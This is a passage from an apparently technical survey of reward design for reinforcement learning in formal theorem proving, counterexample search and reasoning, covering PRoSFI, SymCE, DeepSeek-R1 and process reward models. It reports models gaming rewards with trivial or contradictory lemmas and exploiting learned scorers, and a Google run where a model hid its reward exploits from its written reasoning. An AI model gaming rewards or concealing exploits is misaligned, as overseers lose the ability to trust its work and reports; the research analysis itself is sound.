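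That filter can't help when the theorem's own proof is wrong, because there is no working proof to test. The model could then prove the trivial lemma separately and get a reward of 1. Something similar happened with the theorem that the shortest path from a point to itself has length 0. The model proposed and proved a lemma that the shortest path between two points is no longer than any other path between them. It then made mistakes in deriving the theorem, but the team still trained it on the lemma's proof.

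The training weights limit how far a model could exploit this. Each training example pairs a statement with its proof, so training on the trivial lemma teaches the model to prove that lemma when asked. The model's choice to propose the lemma is part of the theorem's failed proof, which has a weight of 0, so training doesn't reinforce that choice. Adding easy lemmas to a correct proof doesn't raise its weight, because the formula multiplies the estimated chances of all the lemmas. If V is 0.6 for the useful lemma and 0.99 for the trivial one, including both lowers the weight from 0.6 to 0.594.

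The team did not train a model without the filters, so there is little direct evidence of how well they worked. New lemmas made up 37.7% of the stored training examples, but this figure doesn't measure their usefulness. The team also forced the model to propose lemmas for the half of each batch where it was most inclined to do so. When the researchers read some of the lemmas, they found useful decompositions, rewordings of known lemmas and lemmas that did not help, but they did not report how common each kind was. They say the lemmas typically involved no complex ideas.

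### Later rewards for lemmas and conjectures

The 2024 experiment used a model that is now far behind the best provers, but later teams developed the idea in several directions. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, removed the link to a parent theorem. Their model generates conjectures, and its training favors those it can barely prove, which strongly discourages trivial ones. The system proved 28.5% of the statements in Lean Workbook, compared with 13.1% for the best earlier result from expert iteration.

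Conversely, systems that favor difficult statements tend to invent artificially complicated theorems, as Chen and Li (2026) note in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They add that STP needed filters to remove inelegant theorems. So difficulty is no better than ease as a measure of whether a statement is worth proving. *CompassPlay* (2026) compares several alternatives, including one that multiplies a theorem's difficulty by a separate guide score.

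Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, kept the link to the parent theorem and made it stricter. Their 8B model proves in Lean that computer programs meet their specifications. It earns credit for splitting a theorem into lemmas, before it has proved any of them, but only if:

- Lean confirms that the lemmas together imply the theorem,
- the proof of the theorem uses every lemma, and
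- random testing finds no counterexample to any lemma.

The last check is necessary because a false lemma can be even more convenient than a trivial one. A contradictory lemma, such as one stating that a list is both empty and non-empty, implies any theorem. Random testing found at least one false lemma in 32% to 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark.

A split that passes these checks then scores according to how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem:

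score = max(0, 1 − d̄ ÷ d(theorem))

Here d counts the logical and program operators in a statement, and d̄ is a smooth version of the largest count among the lemmas. In the paper's example, the theorem has 18 operators and its two lemmas have 7 and 8. With the smoothing parameter set to 1, d̄ is 8.31 and the score is 0.54. Adding a trivial lemma would slightly raise d̄ and so lower the score.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Verina, a benchmark of 189 programs, from 66.1% to 68.8% at pass@32, a gain of about five programs. The gains at three smaller budgets ranged from 1.1 to 3.2 points. These figures come from a single training run that also included more supervised training on proofs, and no run used a binary reward for comparison. Most of the system's performance came from its search method and earlier fine-tuning.

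### PRoSFI: checking each step of an argument

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) applies formal checking to arguments in ordinary language. In its method, PRoSFI, a model explains its reasoning and then lists the steps in a structured form. Each step has a formal conclusion, the rule it uses and the premises or earlier steps it depends on.

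One puzzle asks whether it is true that Hattie does not gain community respect. The premises are that Hattie has moral courage, that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and that Hattie gains respect if she stands up for hers. A valid answer needs two steps:

1. From the first two premises, Hattie stands up for her principles.
2. From step 1 and the third premise, Hattie gains respect, so the claim is false.

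A program turns each step into a small formal problem, which a tool such as Lean or an automated solver then checks. A step can depend on at most four premises or earlier steps, which makes it harder to hide a long argument inside one step. The reward is:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Right answer, at least one step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the correct format | 0.1 |
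| Incorrect format or other failure | 0 |

PRoSFI gives no separate credit for each verified step. An argument with nine valid steps out of ten gets the same 0.3 as one with none, if both reach the right answer. The model therefore can't earn more by adding easy steps.

The outcome-only reward in the comparison gives 1 for any right answer in the correct format and 0.1 for a wrong one. On a true-or-false question, a model that guesses without a valid argument would average 0.55 under that reward and at most 0.2 under PRoSFI.

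The partial reward matters most early in training. If four of eight attempts have right answers with unverified steps and four have wrong answers, GRPO gives the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all eight answers are right but only one has fully verified steps, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, so training pushes the model away from right answers with steps that aren't fully verified.

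### Accuracy and soundness

Chen, Zhou and Zhang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 puzzles from ProverQA, a set of synthetic logic problems. They tested on 64 hard puzzles and 128 extra-hard ones, with 16 responses to each. Soundness is the share of responses with both a right answer and valid reasoning, as judged by another language model:

| Training | Hard, accuracy | Hard, soundness | Extra-hard, accuracy | Extra-hard, soundness |
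|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only reward | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Before training, the model scored 46.0% for accuracy and 9.0% for soundness on the hard puzzles. Outcome-only training nearly doubled its accuracy, but most of its right answers still came with faulty reasoning. With PRoSFI, the model solved only about one more hard puzzle than with outcome-only training, but its soundness was more than three times as high.

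The pattern was similar on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. On puzzles with eight characters, more than in any training puzzle, PRoSFI raised soundness from 47.9% to 80.9% and accuracy from 94.3% to 97.4%.

Some of the improvement may come from the structured format instead of the reward, because the outcome-only model did not have to list formal steps. The comparison lacks a model that writes the same steps but is rewarded only for its answer. Errors by the judge could also affect the results. Chen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on ten responses from each method. They agreed with all ten for the outcome-only model and found the judge slightly too strict on two PRoSFI responses. This makes it less likely that the judge exaggerated PRoSFI's advantage, though the sample is small.

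Even full reward does not guarantee sound reasoning, because the formal steps may leave out part of the written explanation. A model could in principle write a careless explanation and then a separate, valid list of steps. However, Chen and colleagues found that full reward matched the judge's verdicts much better than a right answer did.

The model in the middle row of the table wrote a complete Lean proof after its reasoning, under the same reward schedule. It earned full reward on only 13.77% of responses to the hard puzzles and 4.35% on the extra-hard ones. When a proof compiled, it was often a single call to an automated tactic such as `simp`. Such a proof can show that the answer is right, but it gives almost no information about whether the reasoning before it is valid.

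The paper states that this version reduced both accuracy and soundness compared with outcome-only training, but its results show this only for the extra-hard puzzles. On the hard puzzles, both scores rose, soundness by 11 points. Complete Lean proofs were still a much weaker training signal than PRoSFI's separate steps, at least for a 7B model with no special training in Lean.

### When verified parts are informative

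The number of verified parts can poorly predict whether the whole proof will succeed. Suppose a theorem needs four lemmas, and the model has an independent 90% chance of proving each of the first three but only a 1% chance of proving the last. A reward of 0.25 per proved lemma would average 0.68, although the model would prove the whole theorem only 0.7% of the time. Dong and colleagues multiply the chances, which here gives 0.7%. Goedel-Code-Prover's score depends mostly on the largest lemma, and PRoSFI gives full reward only to arguments in which every step passes. All three approaches make it hard for several easy parts to make up for a difficult one.

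Proved lemmas and checked steps also need a checked connection to the theorem. If Lean has confirmed that a set of lemmas implies a theorem, proving one of those lemmas completes part of the proof. The nine valid substitutions in Kim and Yun's Olympiad example had no such connection.

Even with this connection, it is hard to measure how much work remains. Li and colleagues found that, given one Verina program their system could verify and one it could not, a raw version of their simplicity score ranked the verified program as simpler about 90% of the time. Some of that accuracy may only reflect that short problems are easier, but GRPO needs a score that can rank different attempts at the same problem.

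The score also works poorly outside program verification. Li and colleagues applied it to human-written lemmas for ten theorems in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and all ten decompositions scored 0. A prover trained on mathematics with this reward would get no credit for breaking those theorems down the way people did.

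## Partial credit in counterexample search and equation solving

Two 2026 experiments on mathematical tasks outside Lean gave nearly opposite results. In a search for counterexamples, a model trained with partial credit solved about as many problems as one trained without it, but was much worse at recognizing true theorems. In step-by-step equation solving, replacing a dense reward with an outcome-only one substantially hurt performance, although the experiment also changed how the training problems were chosen.

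### Two rewards for breaking a false conjecture

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, from October 2026, presents SymCE, a set of 4,707 false conjectures, mostly in undergraduate algebra. The team made each one by deleting a hypothesis from a true theorem. For example, one theorem gives a fourth-degree minimal polynomial for √a + √b if none of a, b and ab is a square in the base field. Without the condition on a, a = 1 and b = 2 over the rational numbers is a counterexample, because 1 + √2 satisfies the quadratic equation x² − 2x − 1 = 0.

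The model answers with a line of Python describing such an object, or with NONE if it finds no counterexample. Each conjecture has its own checking program, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tests every remaining hypothesis and whether the conclusion fails. The team compared two rewards, in which each condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not:

- dense: 0.25 × share of hypotheses met + 0.65 × conclusion broken + 0.10 × correct format − 0.30 × answered NONE − 1.00 × unparseable
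- sparse: conclusion broken − unparseable

As an invented example, the conjecture that every odd number between 1 and 20 is prime has three hypotheses: the number is odd, greater than 1 and less than 20.

| Answer | Hypotheses met | Conclusion broken | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (a valid counterexample) | 3 of 3 | yes | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | no | 0.27 | 0 |
| NONE | | | −0.20 | 0 |
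| Unparseable text in the wrong format | | | −1.00 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | yes | 0.92 | 1 |

The last row shows a flaw in the sparse reward as printed, which gives full reward to 4 even though 4 is even and therefore not a counterexample. In the first training run, the model trained with this reward made the conclusion false on 59% of the test conjectures but gave a valid counterexample on only 50%. A strictly binary reward might have given different results.

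### Equal success, but more false disproofs

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 counterexamples, then trained it with GRPO on about 3,500 other conjectures, with four attempts at each. The training runs for both rewards used the same data and started from the same fine-tuned model. The team repeated the whole procedure with four random seeds.

There were two tests. One had 201 new false conjectures. The other had 347 true theorems in the same format, for which the model should recognize that no counterexample exists. These are average scores for one attempt, with standard deviations across seeds for the two rewards:

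| Training | Counterexamples found | True theorems recognized |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B) | 30% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning only | 34% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 49% ± 2 | 33% ± 4 |
| Sparse reward | 46% ± 3 | 66% ± 4 |

The difference on false conjectures was four or five problems, and the dense reward led in only three of the four runs. With eight attempts, the scores were 66% and 64%. On true theorems, the sparse reward led in every run, by 22 to 42 points.

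The pass rate on counterexamples does not show this difference. Neither do ordinary mathematics benchmarks, since both models averaged 88% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 65% on the harder MATH-500. Training curves would not have revealed it either, because both rewards rose without collapsing in the plotted run.

How much the difference matters depends on what people ask the model. Someone testing a new conjecture usually doesn't know whether it is true. On a mixture of true and false statements, these scores imply that the sparse-trained model would give more right answers if more than about 6% of the statements were true.

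The untrained model's 27% probably understates its ability. It often ran out of space before reaching a verdict, and it scored 86% under a looser scoring rule. So it is unclear whether training with either reward made the model better at recognizing true theorems. The gap between the rewards was about the same under both scoring rules.

### Why guessing paid better than abstaining

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both used only false conjectures. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to produce a "counterexample" to everything, and neither reward gave the model credit for recognizing a true theorem. The two rewards differed in how they scored a failed attempt.

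Under the dense reward, answering 2 in the example scores 0.47 more than answering NONE, so even guesses with no hope of being correct score higher on average than NONE unless more than about 37% of them fail to parse. Under the sparse reward, a wrong guess and NONE both score 0, while unparseable text scores −1. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than NONE only if it is more likely to succeed than to fail to parse. About 18% of the fine-tuned model's answers failed to parse in the first run, so answering NONE may have been better on many hard conjectures early in training.

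Suppose a GRPO group contains three wrong guesses, which each score 0.27 under the dense reward, and one answer of NONE. The guesses get an advantage of 0.58 and NONE gets −1.73, so the dense reward trains the model to guess rather than answer NONE. The sparse reward gives no signal, because all four attempts score 0.

If one of those guesses fails to parse, it gets an advantage of −1.73 under the sparse reward, and the other three attempts each get 0.58. Training then reinforces NONE and the wrong guesses equally.

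The model's behavior fits this explanation. In the first run, it answered NONE on 0% of the false test conjectures after fine-tuning, 2% after dense training and 10% after sparse training. These cautious answers are all wrong, since the conjectures are false. On the conjecture about √a + √b, the dense-trained model found the counterexample a = 1 and b = 2, while the sparse-trained model answered NONE.

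The sparse reward may have made the model more willing to abstain without making it better at telling true statements from false ones. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone distinguishes two classes, regardless of how readily they give either answer. Calculated from the abstention rates and the scores on true theorems in the first run, d′ is about 1.7 for the sparse-trained model and 1.6 for the dense-trained one. These figures are rough because 2% of the test conjectures is only four problems.

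The SymCE team attributes the effect to the partial credit for meeting hypotheses. However, the dense reward also includes a penalty for answering NONE, which accounts for 0.30 of the 0.47 difference in the example. Partial credit accounts for the other 0.17. Training with partial credit but no penalty would show how much each contributes.

An outcome-only reward does not always preserve abstention. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on answerable mathematics questions with a binary reward. The training made the models much less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, with some refusal rates falling by more than 80%. Wrong answers and refusals scored the same, as under SymCE's sparse reward, but unparseable text carried no extra penalty, so a guess could never score lower than a refusal.

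The remedy was to make 10% of the training questions unanswerable and give a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to them. On one set of unanswerable problems, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate from 8% to 85%, while its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%.

Another approach is to penalize wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common scheme with a positive reward for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and −c for a wrong one, answering has a positive expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, that threshold is 50%. Neither SymCE reward penalizes a wrong answer that parses.

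### Other prompts, another model and an audit

The sparse reward's advantage was much smaller when the prompt asked directly whether a theorem was true or false. The sparse-trained models then averaged 75% and the dense-trained ones 71%. The sparse-trained models scored higher in three runs but 15 points lower in the fourth, so the team limits its claim to the prompt used in training. This result suggests that the rewards mainly changed how readily the models abstained.

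Memorization does not seem to explain the original gap. In the first run, the gap was 34 points on theorems whose altered versions had not appeared in reinforcement learning, compared with 31 points on the whole set.

The team repeated the experiment on Gemma-3-4B, from a different model family. Asked directly, Gemma recognized 49% of true theorems before training and 1% after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the dense reward and 59% with the sparse one. The dense-trained model found more counterexamples (39% against 34%). The drop after fine-tuning supports the finding that fine-tuning on counterexamples is harmful. The comparison between rewards is weaker evidence because it comes from a single seed and uses the prompt that gave inconsistent results for Qwen.

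The team also checked whether the models had learned to fool the checking programs. One member judged 177 of the models' answers by hand and agreed with the program on 173. Of the 101 answers the programs had accepted, 99 were valid counterexamples. The team found no sign of exploitation, although one annotator judging 177 answers could miss a rare trick.

An accurate checker does not prevent the guessing problem, because the dense reward gives partial credit to an answer that satisfies two hypotheses even if the conclusion still holds. In one disputed case, the conjecture remained true after the team removed a hypothesis, so the model was correct to answer NONE, but the dense reward would have penalized it.

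### Solving equations one step at a time

O'Keeffe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, trained a small neural network, not a language model, to solve equations for x. At each step, the network chooses an operation such as "subtract b", and algebra software applies it to both sides. The dense reward is the drop in complexity, which counts the nodes and edges in the tree that represents an expression. O'Keeffe's examples count only the left side, which gives these rewards for solving ax + b = 0:

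```
subtract b     -- left side: ax + b → ax, complexity 9 → 5, reward 4
divide by a    -- left side: ax → x, complexity 5 → 1, reward 4
```

The rewards for a series of steps add up to the equation's starting complexity minus its final complexity. The network loses about as much reward for undoing a simplification as it gained for making it, so it gains almost nothing by repeating the two steps. It can still get reward for simplifying an equation that it never solves.

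Some necessary steps receive no reward because they don't reduce the expression's complexity. To solve c(ax + b) + d = 0, for example, the network can first expand the left side to acx + bc + d, but both expressions have a complexity of 17. *Curiosity-driven RL for symbolic equation solving* (O'Keeffe, 2025) used the same reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The average success rate on this equation was only 10% over ten trials. Adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states raised this to 100%. Such bonuses did not help in the 2026 study, which used a network designed for expression trees.

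To test the dense reward, O'Keeffe replaced it with one based only on whether the network solved the equation. The experiment used about 1,000 training equations and 100 test equations, with three seeds and 10 million steps per run. The full system solved 85% of the test equations. The outcome-only version did substantially worse, but O'Keeffe plots its learning curves without listing a final score.

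The outcome-only version also lost its curriculum, which had trained the network more often on equations it rarely solved. This extra training could matter a great deal when success is the only source of reward, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the reward. The outcome-only runs were also much slower, and O'Keeffe had to limit each step to one second, which may have affected the results.

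Other results suggest that the dense reward is not enough on its own and not always needed. With the dense reward but a plain network, PPO solved only 4% of the same test equations. ConPoLe, an earlier system for linear equations, learned from a sparse reward with a different algorithm and scored 92.5% on a set of school equations, compared with 93% for O'Keeffe's system.

O'Keeffe also tested a small penalty for repeating an action, meant to stop the network from getting stuck in loops. On equations that need a change of variables, the penalty lowered average accuracy from 35% to 11%. It hurt accuracy with all three seeds, though less with one of them. An earlier version of the paper reported a slight benefit, based on runs with different seeds. Repeating an action is sometimes useful, for example when taking two square roots to undo a fourth power, but O'Keeffe did not test whether this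 explains the harm.

### Why the tasks may need different rewards

The equation network started untrained, so it rarely reached a solution by chance. If an equation has one five-step solution and the network chooses randomly among 20 actions at each step, it would solve the equation about once in 3.2 million tries. Ten million training steps allow only 2 million five-step tries, so an outcome-only reward would probably give no signal. The fine-tuned SymCE model, by contrast, already found a counterexample for about a third of test conjectures in one attempt, so the sparse reward had many successes to reinforce.

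Partial credit also measures different things in the two tasks. In equation solving, it rewards simpler equations, which are often closer to a solution. Counterexample search gives partial credit to objects that meet a conjecture's hypotheses, which is usually much easier than meeting them while breaking the conclusion. An object that only meets the hypotheses may not help in finding a counterexample.

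*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses this problem for outputs that must satisfy two constraints. Giving 0.5 for each satisfied constraint can make a model stall on half-correct outputs if it is noticeably more likely to produce these than fully correct ones at the start. But if one constraint is much easier than the other, partial credit can help the model learn both quickly, even when a binary reward fails. Both conditions can hold at once, so the theory does not always predict whether partial credit will help.

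The equation experiment also could not have revealed the side effect found in SymCE, because O'Keeffe removed equations that the algebra software could not solve and gave the network no option to abstain.

### What may carry over to Lean

Neither study trains a Lean prover. Like the SymCE model, provers usually start reinforcement learning with some ability to succeed, and like the equation network, they need long sequences of correct steps. A dense reward is therefore most likely to help on theorems that the prover almost never proves, as long as the credit, including any credit for proved lemmas, measures real progress.

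The abstention problem matters most for systems that can report that a statement is false or that they have found no proof. Rewarding valid steps could make such a system keep trying to prove false statements. Kim and Yun's tactic penalties could have the opposite effect, because the system would lose less reward by ending a failed proof than by adding another tactic. A fair comparison of rewards would include some false statements and measure how the prover responds to them.

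The closest evidence from Lean favors partial credit. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also created conjectures by dropping a hypothesis from a theorem, but required Lean proofs of the counterexamples. An 8B model proposes a counterexample, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B tries to prove that it works. Any counterexample must violate the dropped hypothesis, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. A proof that the dropped hypothesis can fail therefore earns partial credit of 0.2, and a proof of the counterexample earns 0.8.

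The team used these rewards as weights in expert iteration and compared them with a reward for the main proof alone:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main proof only | 43% | 46% | 47% |
| With partial credit | 49% | 52% | 54% |

A six-point gain on 3,000 validation problems is about 180 problems, far more than any gain from tactic-level rewards in Kim and Yun's experiment. But partial credit also added the easier proofs to the prover's training data, so some of the gain may have come from the extra examples.

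The prover can earn this partial credit without using the proposed counterexample. In one problem, the dropped hypothesis is that the 13th term of a sequence is not 420, so the easier task is to prove that some sequence has 420 as its 13th term. A sequence of all 420s is enough, even if it breaks every other condition in the problem. Li and colleagues prompted the prover to use the proposed example, but Lean does not enforce this, and they found that the prover often did not use it. They also warn that a model can come to favour short, easy proofs, so they gave the easier proof less weight and regulated proof length.

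It is also somewhat unclear what the scores measure. An earlier draft gave the wrong target in its worked example, a sequence that satisfies the theorem's conclusion instead of one that violates it. The corrected paper warns that the model outputs from that draft do not show how well the model performs on the correct target.

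## Why DeepSeek-R1 rejected process reward models

Most of the dense rewards discussed so far came from programs that apply fixed rules. No such program can check an argument in ordinary language, so developers who want to reward its steps usually train a process reward model (PRM) to score them. DeepSeek tried this for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, but abandoned it. Its prover team later cited R1 when justifying the binary reward for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. DeepSeek's three objections to PRMs are reasonable, but it published no measurements of a PRM, and two of the objections are much weaker in Lean.

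### The reward DeepSeek used

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models with 671 billion parameters. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, while R1 also had supervised fine-tuning and training on general requests. R1-Zero's reward is the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. A program determines the accuracy reward by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or running the model's code on test cases. The model receives the format reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags.

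This sum is not strictly binary, because a wrong answer can still earn the format reward. But once every attempt in a group has the right format, the format reward adds the same amount to each, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean, which leaves a binary reward.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Rewarding only correct answers and correct format can therefore produce a strong reasoning model. DeepSeek reports no matching run with a PRM, so we can't tell whether using a PRM would have done better.

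DeepSeek still used some dense or learned rewards to train R1. It rewarded R1 for the share of its reasoning that was in the right language, which stopped the model from mixing Chinese and English. In a test on a 7B model, this reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which no simple rule can check. It added these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement learning stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

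### Three objections and little data

The company explains its decision in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version that *Nature* published in September 2025. It gives three objections to PRMs:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people cannot label enough steps by hand.
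3. A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the training process.

R1-Zero's output illustrates the first two objections. In one example, the model squares both sides twice to solve an equation with nested square roots, then writes "Wait, wait" and starts to re-evaluate its work. The squaring was valid algebra, but it is unclear whether a PRM should reward it if the model later abandons that approach. Such revisions became more common during training, when words like "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

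DeepSeek supports its third objection by citing earlier research rather than its own results. The supplement's discussion of PRMs includes no scores, training curves or description of the PRM. DeepSeek concludes that the benefits were limited compared with the extra computation required, which is a weaker claim than saying PRMs do not work. It adds that its own failure with PRMs does not mean they cannot produce good reasoning models.

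DeepSeek also found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search. Both are less risky than training against the PRM, because they only select among outputs the model already produces.

The supplement includes a graph of reward exploitation, but it is for the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek trained that reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, with another language model judging which response in each pair was better. Over about 700 training steps, the helpfulness reward rose while the pass@1 of the model being trained fell on Codeforces programming problems. The graph's scale runs from 28% to 36%, so the fall was at most about eight percentage points.

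This is some evidence that training against a learned reward can do harm, but the helpfulness model scored whole responses, not reasoning steps. The model being trained may also have lost some coding skill because it was training on other kinds of request. Human ratings that fell while the reward rose would be clearer evidence that it was exploiting the reward.

Even a fairly accurate scorer can mislead training on hard problems, where the model most needs help. Suppose a scorer accepts every correct solution and 2% of incorrect ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, 98% of the accepted solutions are correct, but if it solves the problem only 1% of the time, about a third are, so training mostly reinforces mistakes.

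### DeepSeekMath had favored step rewards

A year earlier, DeepSeek had published a result more favorable to PRMs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compared two learned rewards on a 1.3B model. Outcome supervision used a reward model to give each solution a single score, while process supervision used a PRM to score every step. Process supervision did better on two benchmarks, although the paper shows this only in a graph.

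The method normalizes the step scores across all the steps in a group. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and every later step. Here is an invented group of two solutions:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A, PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Solution A, advantage | 2.03 | 1.26 | 0.77 |
| Solution B, PRM score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
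| Solution B, advantage | −2.03 | −2.80 | −1.55 |

The first steps of the two solutions have the same score but opposite advantages, because solution B goes wrong later. The formula can also encourage padding. If solution A adds a fourth step that restates something true and scores 0.9, the advantage of its first step rises from 2.03 to 2.45. A model could therefore gain by adding unnecessary steps even if the PRM judged every step's validity correctly.

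Both sides of this comparison used learned reward models, so it does not test a PRM against the rule-based rewards that R1 later used. The closest test in *DeepSeekMath* compares GRPO with a learned reward to a simpler method that reinforces all solutions with right answers equally. GRPO did better, but it also penalized bad solutions, which the simpler method ignored, so the gain may have come from those penalties instead of the learned reward.

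The 2024 team also tried retraining the reward model as the model producing the answers improved, since an old reward model may not judge new kinds of solution well. They trained it on fresh solutions mixed with 10% older data. Two rounds of this significantly improved a small (7B) model, with most of the benefit in the first round. The team listed better PRMs among its priorities for future research.

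### What changed between the two projects

DeepSeek's main 2024 run differed from R1-Zero's in several ways that could affect how well a PRM works:

| | DeepSeekMath, main run | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 671 billion |
| Attempts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Maximum tokens per attempt | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Weight of the drift penalty | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Source of the reward | Learned reward model | Rules for answers and format |

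R1-Zero could write up to 64 times as much per attempt, and longer solutions give a PRM more chances to make a mistake. If a PRM judges each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge every step correctly in about 90% of 10-step solutions but only about 5% of 300-step solutions.

R1-Zero also trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, about 5.3 million in total, which would have given it many chances to find a PRM's weaknesses. Its drift penalty had one-fortieth of the weight, and DeepSeek reset the penalty's reference point to the latest model every 400 steps. The model could therefore move far from the kind of text a PRM had been trained to score.

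These differences make it plausible that a PRM would help in a short run on a small model and fail in a long run on a large one. But DeepSeek did not vary them one at a time, so the two papers cannot show which differences mattered. Results from small models also may not carry over to large ones. In DeepSeek's early work on R1, reinforcement learning on 7B and 16B models gave no meaningful improvement on AIME, while larger models improved substantially.

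### Do the objections apply to Lean?

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning data because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. Lean removes that difficulty and also changes all three objections to step rewards.

Defining a step is much easier in Lean because the syntax determines where each tactic begins and ends. But tactics vary greatly in size. One call to `nlinarith` can replace several lines of argument, and a `have` line can contain the entire proof of a lemma. A developer still has to decide whether such a line should get one score or several, but that choice is much clearer than how to divide a page of prose into steps.

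Labels are also easy to get and reliable in Lean, which reports errors whenever it checks a proof, including the new kinds of proof that a model learns to write during training. People label less consistently. According to *DeepSeekMath*, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of reasoning steps, are wrong, even though trained annotators labelled them carefully. Lean's errors still need some interpretation, as Kim and Yun's rule for tactics after the first error shows, but no one has to train a model to produce them.

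However, these advantages apply only to the Lean code. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover first reason in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. Kim and Yun avoided the problem by training models that wrote only code. When a prover writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short proof, the first two objections still apply to most of its output.

The third objection changes more fundamentally. A model can fool Lean about whether a step is valid only by exploiting a fault in the software or in how the developer uses it. Such faults exist, as DeepSeek's false proofs showed, but developers can fix them without retraining a scorer. The larger problem is that a valid step may make no progress, as with the nine correct substitutions in Kim and Yun's Olympiad example.

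To reward progress, a developer could train a model to estimate the chance of finishing the proof from each point. This would bring back the third objection, because the prover could learn to exploit errors in those estimates. When DeepSeek tried to use tree search for R1, it used a similar model, called a value model, to estimate how promising a partial answer was. It found this model hard to train in enough detail to keep improving the system.

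Another option is to have the prover try to finish the proof several times from each step and score the step by how many of these continuations Lean accepts. This avoids a learned scorer but takes a lot of compute. With 32 attempts of 10 tactics each and 8 continuations from every tactic, Lean would have to check 2,560 extra proofs per theorem. If each continuation had a 1% chance of success, all eight would fail 92% of the time, so most steps on a hard theorem would still score 0.

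### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

Rewards that depend on a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning less honest. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. They give it as an example of why Google does not penalize the content of reasoning.

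Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Terms related to reward exploitation became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of exploitation in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of exploits that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

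Suppose the 26% increase reflects the true number of exploits. For every 100 exploits at the start, the model mentioned 89 and hid 11. At the end there would be 126, of which it mentioned 80 and hid 46. Hidden exploits would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth. Anyone who judged the model by how often it used suspicious terms would have seen a large improvement.

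In a comparable run after Google removed "thought visibility", mentions of exploitation stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

A PRM that scores ordinary-language reasoning could have a similar effect, because a model may learn to write steps that score well without changing how it reaches its answer. To guard against this kind of interference, DeepSeek trained R1 with a helpfulness reward model that scored only the final summary, although its harmlessness reward model scored the reasoning too.

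Google's result is much weaker evidence against rewards for Lean tactics. A prover cannot hide an invalid tactic by leaving it out of its explanation, because Lean checks the tactics themselves. The Google run also penalized suspicious reasoning instead of rewarding correct steps. The published figures do not show how the penalty affected the model's ability to solve problems.

The risk is greater for provers that reason before writing a proof. If a prover wrote that it planned to exploit a bug in Lean, penalizing that sentence might teach it to stop mentioning the bug while it continued to submit false proofs. Those proofs would still earn full reward, and the developer would lose a useful warning.

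## Learned step scores and composite rewards: collapse and remedies

DeepSeek gave no figures for the PRM it tried while developing R1, but other teams have reported what happened when they trained models against learned step scores. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *Stop Summation*. When they added up a PRM's step scores, as reinforcement learning normally does, training collapsed at step 25. Their remedy, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. With PURE, the model began to exploit the PRM only at about step 270, and training stayed stable when they also checked the final answers to a tenth of the problems.

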